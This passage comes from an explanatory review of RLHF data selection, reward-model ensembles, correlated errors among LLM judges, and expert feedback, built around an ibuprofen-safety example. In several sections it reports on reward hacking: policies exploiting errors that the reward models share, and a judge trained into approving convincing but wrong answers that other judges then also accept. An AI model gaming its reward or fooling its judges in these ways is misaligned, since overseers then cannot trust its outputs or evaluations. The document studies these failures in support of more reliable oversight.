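| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
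| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

Plain PPO, with the original reward model and no new feedback, had a safety cost of 3.92 and a helpfulness score of −2.32. Sampling answers and filtering them by the same reward model's scores gave a safety cost of 2.84 and a helpfulness score of −1.02.

Conflict selection beat random selection in all twelve comparisons. On helpfulness, it led by 1.6 to 2.3 points at every threshold, and the worst conflict run scored more than a point higher than the best random run.

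### How much of the gain comes from the conflicts?

At the strictest threshold, gold feedback on randomly chosen examples achieved about two-thirds of conflict selection's safety improvement over plain PPO. Random selection lowered the cost from 3.92 to −0.64, while conflict selection lowered it to −2.90.

The effect of the threshold is also puzzling. A stricter threshold selects fewer pairs, and Liu and colleagues take the better results as a sign that the most extreme conflicts are the most useful to review. But results also improved, from 2.29 to −0.64, with randomly chosen sets that shrank by the same amount. A large amount of new feedback may have harmed the reward model in the looser settings, or results may vary a lot from run to run. It's hard to tell because the paper gives one number per setting, without error bars. Between thresholds of 1.4 and 1.5, the safety results with gold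 feedback hardly change.

No people gave feedback in these experiments, although the method's name includes "human-in-the-loop". With gold feedback, the same model also provided the feedback and scored the results, which favors any method that uses more of its feedback. The GPT-4o columns partly answer this objection, because different models did the two jobs there and the safety costs were even lower. The experiments can't show how the method performs when human reviewers are tired, disagree with each other or miss the harm.

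The set-up may also have made conflicts unusually informative. Liu and colleagues trained the two models on mostly different categories of harm, so each had information the other lacked. In ordinary RLHF, the policy and the reward model probably share more of their gaps, which would make conflicts between them less informative.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the trained policies still conflicted with the gold model. They write that on the safety task, the rank measure decreased slightly as the threshold rose, but the values they report for conflict selection increase, from 0.0019 to 0.32 to 0.34 with gold feedback and from 0.0007 to 0.10 to 0.11 with GPT-4o feedback.

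Some of these figures are also hard to reconcile. One safety run ended with an average PACS of 0.0003. For the average to be that low, the standardised likelihood and score would have to be almost identical for nearly every answer, so both should rank the answers in almost the same order. But the rank correlation for that run is 0.0019, about what two unrelated rankings would give. The gold-model grades don't depend on these measures, but the figures are a poor basis for claims about why the method works.

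### Harmful answers without a conflict

If answer A in the four-answer example is harmful and the scores are in the same order as the likelihoods, every PACS is zero. The prompt never reaches a reviewer, and training makes the harmful answer more common.

The three-answer example with a shared failure is less extreme. The policy gives a harmful answer 70% of the time, a refusal 25% and a helpful answer 5%, and the scores are 1, 0 and 1. The selection method draws eight answers. In about 61% of cases, they include the harmful answer and the refusal but not the helpful answer. Likelihood and score then agree completely, and PACS is zero throughout. A typical draw that does include the helpful answer has five harmful answers, two refusals and one helpful answer. If the method standardises within the prompt, the values are:

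| Answer | Number in the draw | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 2 | 1.23 |
| Safe and helpful | 1 | 2.88 |

The mean is 0.72, about half the loosest safety threshold in the experiments. The two acceptable answers account for nearly all of the conflict. If the prompt passed the threshold, reviewers would see the harmful answer too, because the method sends them every sampled answer to a selected prompt. A harmful answer that both models favor can reach a reviewer, but only if other answers to the same prompt cause a conflict.

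Liu and colleagues rely on a strong starting policy. They describe theirs as already good at general safety, with gaps for certain kinds of harm. If harmful answers are unlikely under the policy, a high reward-model score for one creates a conflict that the method can detect. That assumption is reasonable for many familiar harms, but it excludes cases where a harmful answer is likely under the policy and also gets a high score.

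With a strong policy, the method can miss the most dangerous reward-model errors. It measures conflicts only on answers that the policy generates, and those errors may concern answers that the policy almost never generates. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the policy writes the table of invented "safe" doses once in 10,000 answers. Eight samples will include the table less than 0.1% of the time, but a long training run with a weak KL penalty could still generate it and reinforce it. Repeating the selection during training would help, because the table would appear in more samples as the policy came to write it more often.

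### Reviewing conflicts or discarding them

The idea of comparing the two models on individual prompts is older than PACS. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used questions and answers from Stack Exchange to train ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, then combined them in RLHF. Beyond a certain quality, improving either model no longer improved the result.

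To find out why, Lu and colleagues took two of the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts and compared the best reward model's preferences with human judgements. The model's preferences differed from the human judgements on 35–40% of the pairs, although it did well on the standard preference test. When they removed the prompts with these mismatches and repeated the training, the results improved significantly.

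They then developed an automatic measure, SEAM, to replace the human judgements. For each prompt, SEAM compares a good answer with about 30 answers known to be worse. One version gets the worse answers from GPT-4, another takes them from similar questions, and a third generates them with adversarial attacks on the reward model. Whenever the reward model scores a worse answer above the good one, SEAM multiplies the difference in scores by the worse answer's log-likelihood per token. It then adds up these products. Removing the 20% of prompts with the lowest SEAM values improved RLHF performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference.

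SEAM is meant to flag bad answers that the policy is likely to give and the reward model overrates, which is the shared failure that PACS misses. SEAM can detect it because GPT-4, or the way the examples are built, shows which answer is worse. It can't flag a harm that this outside source also misses.

But the formula doesn't fully carry out the idea. A log-likelihood is negative, and Lu and colleagues treat the lowest totals as the worst. Suppose the reward model overrates two bad answers by one point each. One has a log-likelihood of −1.81 per token, the average for GPT-4's answers, and the other has −9.32, the average for one of the adversarial attacks. Each adds its log-likelihood to the total, so the answer that the policy is far less likely to give counts more. In the experiments, the version with GPT-4's answers worked best and the adversarial version worst.

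Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the flagged prompts and adding training data based on them for both models. This worked about as well as adding such data for every prompt, and 4% better than adding it for randomly chosen prompts.

Several later methods avoid conflicts when they select training data. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the reward model's score gap with the gap in DPO's implicit reward. In one of their examples, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the implicit reward favored the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average, so a method that looked for conflicts would rank this pair near the top. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the sizes of the gaps. This gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, and the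 pair is not selected. GPT-4 agreed more often with the reward model's labels on pairs chosen this way.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that score gaps and implicit-reward gaps were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Some pairs with a strongly positive gap by one measure had a strongly negative gap by the other. By contrast, the implicit-reward gaps from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated. Deng and colleagues convert each gap into a probability that the label is correct and combine the probabilities p₁ and p₂ as

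p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

If the two sources give 0.9 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.5, and the pair is unlikely to be chosen. If both give 0.9, the combined value is 0.988. Training on the top 10% of the pairs raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of chat quality, by 3 to 8 percentage points over training on all of them.

The formula assumes that the two sources err independently once the true label is fixed. This assumption fails when the sources share a gap. If both assign 90% confidence to a friendly but harmful answer for the same wrong reason, the second adds no information, but the formula still raises the confidence to 98.8%.

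Discarding the pairs on which the policy and the reward model disagree takes less work than reviewing them, and it can remove many wrong labels. But if the policy has a harmful habit, this also removes the pairs the policy could learn the most from, because a reward model that corrects the habit must disagree with the policy. Someone therefore has to review a pair to know whether to keep it.

### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

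Most research on active selection, in which an algorithm chooses the examples to label, focuses on the uncertainty of one kind of prediction. A common approach is to train several small scoring networks on the same data and treat the spread of their scores as uncertainty. Recent results are mixed.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways to choose a pair of answers for labelling. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote answers, a set of scoring networks predicted their scores, and the selection rule chose two of them. A language model then judged which was better. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting datasets to fine-tune a policy with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model on UltraFeedback prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

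| Selection rule | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap, by random draws (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap, by optimistic bounds (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair gave worse policies than choosing at random, but for the reward model the difference was within the range that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. The two best practical rules selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. DeltaUCB, for example, selects the pair with the largest difference between the upper end of one answer's score range and the lower end of the other's. Policies did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either rule than with 60,000 chosen at random.

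These rules reduce the number of labels needed, but they aren't designed to find unknown harms. They select for a large gap between predicted scores, and a reward model that doesn't distinguish the friendly "yes, that's fine" from the warning about bleeding will predict a small gap. The four policy tests cover mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat quality, so they don't directly measure harmful answers.

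Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite, labeling pairs whose scores are close. Suppose the estimated score gap is 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, so a label for the second pair is more useful for learning which answer people prefer. Zhao and Jun's criterion therefore divides the uncertainty of a gap by its size. In their experiments, this criterion reached the same accuracy as existing methods with fewer labels.

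The two recommendations serve different aims. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, and it is most likely to be wrong on close calls. Melikidze and colleagues want training data for a policy, and two clearly different answers give a less noisy training signal than two similar ones.

Zhao and Jun's theory also assumes that the true preference is a fixed function of features the model represents. If those features don't capture bleeding risk, the model can estimate the gap between two responses precisely and still get its sign wrong. The method would then treat the pair as settled and select other pairs for labeling.

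*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following. The researchers used DPO to train four models of up to 7 billion parameters on the models' own fresh answers. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

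Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge. Random selection lowered the model's average score on general tests by 9.6 points, with some runs collapsing and others not. With active selection, the average hardly changed. But they tested only one active method, and AI judges supplied all the labels.

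Poor uncertainty estimates may explain some of the disappointing results. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and suggests that most earlier studies would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modeling instead of a generic pretrained one.

### Searching where the models agree

Errors that a model makes with confidence are hard to find by any of these methods. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) trace such errors in ordinary classifiers to biases in the training data. The classifier gives no sign of these errors, so finding them requires correct labels from an outside source. They first group the examples by their features and by the classifier's confidence. They then request a few labels from different groups and use more of the labeling budget on groups where errors turn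 up.

The same approach could supplement conflict selection in RLHF. Developers could reserve part of the feedback budget for prompts on which likelihood and score agree. If 1% of those prompts lead to a harmful answer, a random sample of 300 will include at least one that does 95% of the time. Harmful answers often cluster by subject, so developers could find them with fewer labels by first grouping the prompts by subject. One bad answer about blood thinners would be a reason to review more questions about them, whether or not the models conflict. But the reviewer who reads that first answer has to know about the bleeding risk to recognize the harm.

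## Would more reward models or a different judge catch what both miss?

Averaging several reward models removes the errors that each one makes separately, but not the errors that all of them make. Suppose k reward models score answers on a common scale. Each one's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k].

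With σ = 1, five models have the following results:

| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 2.0 |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each model's error variance is shared with the others and half is its own. Averaging five models cuts the unshared part from 0.5 to 0.1 of a single model's error variance but leaves the shared part at 0.5, so adding more models can't bring the total below 0.5.

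If all five reward models overrate the friendly "yes, that's fine" by one point relative to the warning about bleeding, their average does too. At β = 0.1, that error multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 22,000, the same as with a single reward model.

### Ensembles of reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much averaging helps. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, using a different seed each time. From the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they built two kinds of five-member ensemble, one whose members each came from a different pretraining run and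 one whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different ones more than half the time.

The researchers then used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-N. A larger reward model compared these summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy. It preferred the selected summary 90% of the time when the ensemble that chose it had members that differed in pretraining, 87.3% when the members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model chose it. The larger model had trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors.

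Several exploits persisted in reinforcement learning even when the ensemble's members had varied pretraining. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, the policy used lists in about half of its answers. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long and copied about twice as much text from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote short, vague summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, the members of the ensemble rewarded the same change.

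Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy toward text unlike the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Using a new pretraining seed changes the weights a reward model starts from, but it doesn't add a comparison in which a rater rejected a needless list.

### What the scores can't reveal

Disagreement between reward models is a poor warning sign of shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that it measures only the part of the error that the models don't share. For five models whose errors each have a standard deviation of 1, raising the correlation between those errors from 0 to 0.5 halves the models' average disagreement, from 0.8 to 0.4, but triples the variance of the error in their average score. A developer who relied on disagreement would wrongly conclude that the ensemble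 had become more reliable.

They also prove that no other statistic computed from the scores can reveal the shared part of the error. Suppose five reward models all score the friendly "yes" one point above the warning. The "yes" may really be one point better, or it may be three points worse, with every model overrating it by four. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence or further assumptions can tell the two cases apart.

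There is also a limit to the damage that best-of-N can do. If the error in the averaged score has variance v, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log N) on average, apart from any error shared by all answers to the prompt. With N = 16 and an error variance of 1 for each model, this limit is 2.4 points for a single model, 1.8 for five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1 for five with uncorrelated errors. The average loss in true quality, compared with the best of the 16 answers, is at most twice this limit.

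The bound assumes that, for the answers the search actually produces, the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. This is plausible for a fixed policy and a moderate N. But in RLHF the policy keeps changing in response to the scores, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't apply if the assumption fails during training.

An outside measure of quality can expose shared error, but noise in that measure looks exactly like shared error because it changes every model's apparent error by the same amount. Using two outside measures whose own errors are independent can cancel out the noise. Afrin and Shihab turned this into a certificate and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers. The certificate was valid but useless with only 80 pairs of answers, because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61 while the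 typical variance estimate was 0.017. Reducing the allowance to that level would take around 100,000 pairs.

The same experiment shows how little an ensemble of weak judges can achieve. Five judges scored 32 answers per problem from a small model that was right only 3% of the time. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the test problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct one on only 10%. That was about 3 percentage points better than using one judge. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the judges by their error correlations did not reliably beat a plain average.

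### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Models from other companies might offer more independence than new random seeds. To test this, researchers first have to allow for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do so with a measure called CAPA:

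CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, computed from the probabilities they give to each option. The expected agreement is the same probability for two independent models that are right as often as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 0.813. If the observed agreement is 0.9, CAPA is 0.46. Independent models score 0, and higher values mean more similar mistakes.

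Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA, a measure of model similarity. Much of this correlation reflects the models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

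They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The study is correlational, and it measures similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure on two public leaderboards: how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choices would give 33%. It was 42% among 349 models on the other, where random choices would give 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the figure by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis accounted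 for developer and architecture.

A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it evaluates will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Still, a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes in total, so the rise in similarity doesn't mean developers should prefer weaker judges.

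Judges on a panel also tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 preference pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes the nine worth about two independent judges by the formula for the variance of an average. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%.

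A unanimous verdict was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. On 1,000 items from a language-inference test, where judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, all nine judges agreed on 319 and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The correct label is the majority view of 100 people, and some items are ambiguous, so part of the 9.1% may be reasonable disagreement with that majority. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Kohli also tried keeping only the most accurate judge from each family, which left slightly fewer effective votes than the full panel.

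Even a complete table of pairwise correlations doesn't show how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three are wrong together 12.5% of the time if their errors are fully independent, 25% of the time if the number of wrong judges is always odd, and never if it is always even.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the difference with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 5.2% of 330 competition math problems, whereas standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. No vote or selection among the 67 answers can be right on those problems. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

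### Finding shared errors without labels

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study false agreement, in which two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The share of false claims that both models accept is the share expected if their errors were independent, plus an extra share from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate second judge can therefore reduce shared errors more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

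Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They read each model's verdict in two ways. One was its own yes-or-no answer, and the other was a linear probe on its internal activations, which they trained on labelled claims. They used two types of probe. The table compares pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families:

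| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes but hardly changed the rate of false agreement. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

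Reading the models' activations did not make their errors more independent either. When outputs and mass-mean probes accepted claims equally often, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes, but nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. The correlation of errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs, a difference small enough to be chance. Errors were clearly more correlated for logistic probes than for outputs, partly because both probes in a pair had trained on the same examples.

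The study also offers a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The proportion of pairs where this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the consistency floor.

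Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and don't reveal the error.

After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor (the minimum false agreement that can be proven without labels) covered 30% to 78% of the false agreement in outputs, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what both models accepted was false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

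When neither model detects a harm, the method's lower bound on errors can be zero. Two judges that have never learned about the bleeding risk may both accept "ibuprofen is safe with this drug" and reject "ibuprofen is unsafe with this drug". Their answers are consistent but wrong, so the method is better at detecting inconsistent judgments than missing knowledge.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to rank claims that both models accept by how likely they are to be false. With mass-mean probes, it ranked a randomly chosen false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar datasets and about 64% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. Using both models' activations worked no better than using those of the better model alone, and a logistic probe trained simply to recognise truth reached 90% on the familiar datasets.

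### Judges that commit to an answer first

A judge may approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, even when the judge can identify the right one. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how training can exploit this. The language model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems, then judged them without seeing the correct solutions. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval rate did not rise faster than accuracy.

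Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's rose from 76% to 92%. A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to agree still accepted 55% of wrong answers. Training against this panel made the problem worse. By the end, the panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%.

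Telling the judge to recompute the solution before deciding did not solve the problem, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. But when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, the rate dropped to 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout. Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the proposed answer worked equally well. The last column of this table combines Zhou's acceptance rates after training with the policy's 20% accuracy:

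| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judges the proposed answer | 97% | 91% | 21% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept it | 64% | 55% | 23% |
| Qwen solves the problem first, then compares | 97% | 1% | 96% |

Approval from three model families therefore provides almost no information about these answers, while one model that works independently provides a lot. When Zhou used the independent solutions as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so this reward prevented the exploit without teaching the policy to solve more problems.

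The method works because a judge that has committed to its own answer can approve a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its rate of false approvals therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

That low error rate depends on an unusual experimental setup. Zhou deliberately stopped the policy from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model, allowed to reason as the judge, solved 93% of the problems, so it was capable of catching nearly every error. When the policy could also reason, its accuracy was 84% and the judge's approval rate was only about 9 percentage points higher, so training had a much smaller gap to exploit.

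Committing first can backfire when the judge can't solve the task. In a programming test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem, and a judge selected one. Without committing first, an 8-billion-parameter judge's approval rate for the selected programs was 38 percentage points higher than their true success rate. Committing first cut the gap to 23 points. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

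The method also needs answers that a computer can compare exactly, such as numbers, whereas two good replies about a headache can use entirely different words. Zhou suggests that for open-ended answers, a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria before reading the answer, but does not test this.

Having the judge commit to an answer first doesn't help when the judge and the policy share a gap, even if the judge is accurate overall, because it needs to be right on the problems the policy gets wrong. A judge that solves 93% of all problems would still approve every error if it failed on exactly the problems the policy fails on and made the same mistakes. If it has never learned about the bleeding risk, it will write "yes, ibuprofen is fine" and then approve the policy's identical advice. Committing first is more promising for the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which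 scored the correct option highest until a user suggested a wrong one.

### When does a second judge add information?

A second judge's approval is evidence that an answer is right only if, among the answers the first judge approved, the second judge approves right ones more often than wrong ones. Suppose 80% of the answers the first judge approves are right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the second judge approves 90% of those right answers. If it also approves 20% of the wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by 90/20, and 95% of the answers that pass both judges are right. If it instead approves 90% of the wrong ones, the figure stays at 80%.

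Developers can estimate these two approval rates by having informed people label a sample of the answers that the first judge approved. The sample should come from the current policy, since training can make a judge much less useful. In Zhou's experiment, unanimous approval by the three families multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.7 at the start of training, but by less than 1.2 afterward.

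A judge from another model family is still a reasonable first choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking with a model from a different family was often more useful than self-checking. A second judge like this helps most when it can solve problems that the first can't, or when the first judge's errors come from a preference for its own style.

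For the ibuprofen question, a second judge adds information if it knows about the bleeding risk and uses that knowledge despite the answer's friendly tone. A judge that hasn't learned about the risk, even one from another company, will probably approve the same advice, and its approval will make the advice look safer than it is.

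## What supervision supplies knowledge that neither model has?

When the reference policy and the reward model both favor a friendly "yes, that's fine", the correction has to come from outside both models, for example from a pharmacist, a drug reference or a patient's later symptoms. If the reward model already represents the bleeding risk but gives more weight to the friendly tone, the correction needs only feedback that tone shouldn't count, not a new medical fact. That feedback doesn't help with a harm that the reward model doesn't represent.

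### Expert labels, and prompts that reach the harm

Experts can label a harm only if it appears in the examples they see, and a random sample may include few examples of a rare harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten. An automatic detector helps, but most of the messages it flags may be false alarms. If it catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of other messages, only about 8% of the flagged messages are real cases. Selecting prompts where the base model's likelihood and the reward model's score conflict doesn't help find a harm when both models favor the harmful answer.

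Developers therefore need to name the harm first and write prompts for it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) built their prompts from a grid of three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness. The grid includes users who only hint at a severe problem, and a random sample could easily miss them.

OpenAI's procedure for mental health had five steps:

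1. Staff listed the types of potential harm and wrote guides describing ideal and undesired responses.
2. They measured the problem with tests and real conversations.
3. Outside experts reviewed the definitions and policies.
4. OpenAI trained the model further and changed the product.
5. Staff measured again and repeated the work where needed.

More than 170 clinicians took part, some rating responses and others writing ideal ones. Answers written by clinicians can correct a mistake that all the sampled answers share. If both sampled answers recommend ibuprofen without mentioning the risk of bleeding, a pharmacist can write a third that warns about it. Fine-tuning on the pharmacist's answer makes the warning more likely, and comparing that answer with the sampled ones trains the reward model to score it higher.

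OpenAI reported large improvements:

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in ChatGPT traffic (estimate) | Fall by clinicians' ratings of hard cases | Automated score on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other two columns is an earlier GPT-5, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The automated scores measure only how well responses follow OpenAI's own guides. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the responses improved, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides this work. None of the figures measures whether users fared better afterwards.

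Experts also disagree about what a good response is. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models on eight factors. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

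The three psychiatrists disagreed systematically, with gaps of up to 1.69 points between raters on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the user engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. If they rate a response 5, 3 and 1, the average is 3, the same as for a response that all three rate 3. Jafari and colleagues argue that hiring more raters won't resolve such differences, and recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

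The clinicians who worked with OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on how often they approved responses. Two raters who each approve 80% of responses at random would agree 68% of the time.

Specialists' time is the main constraint. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, parents judged 1,021 answers across all 12 categories of harm, but specialists reviewed only two categories, giving 130 judgements of acceptability and 104 comparisons. A developer may not need many more labels than that per category. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised task. But with so few examples, one expert's philosophy can shape the whole result.

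Expert labels work very well for the ibuprofen question. If only 10% of ordinary raters know about the bleeding risk, sending such questions to pharmacists raises that share to nearly 100%, and the answer with the warning wins almost every comparison. Expert labels don't help with harms that the experts don't know about, or harms that nobody thought to write a prompt for.

### Pairs that break a false cue

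A reward model can give high scores to a feature that people don't value. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites formed a pair that differed mainly in that feature. When people judged 100 pairs per feature, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

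Small imbalances in the training data may explain part of this. In 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences but at −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models with counterfactual pairs:

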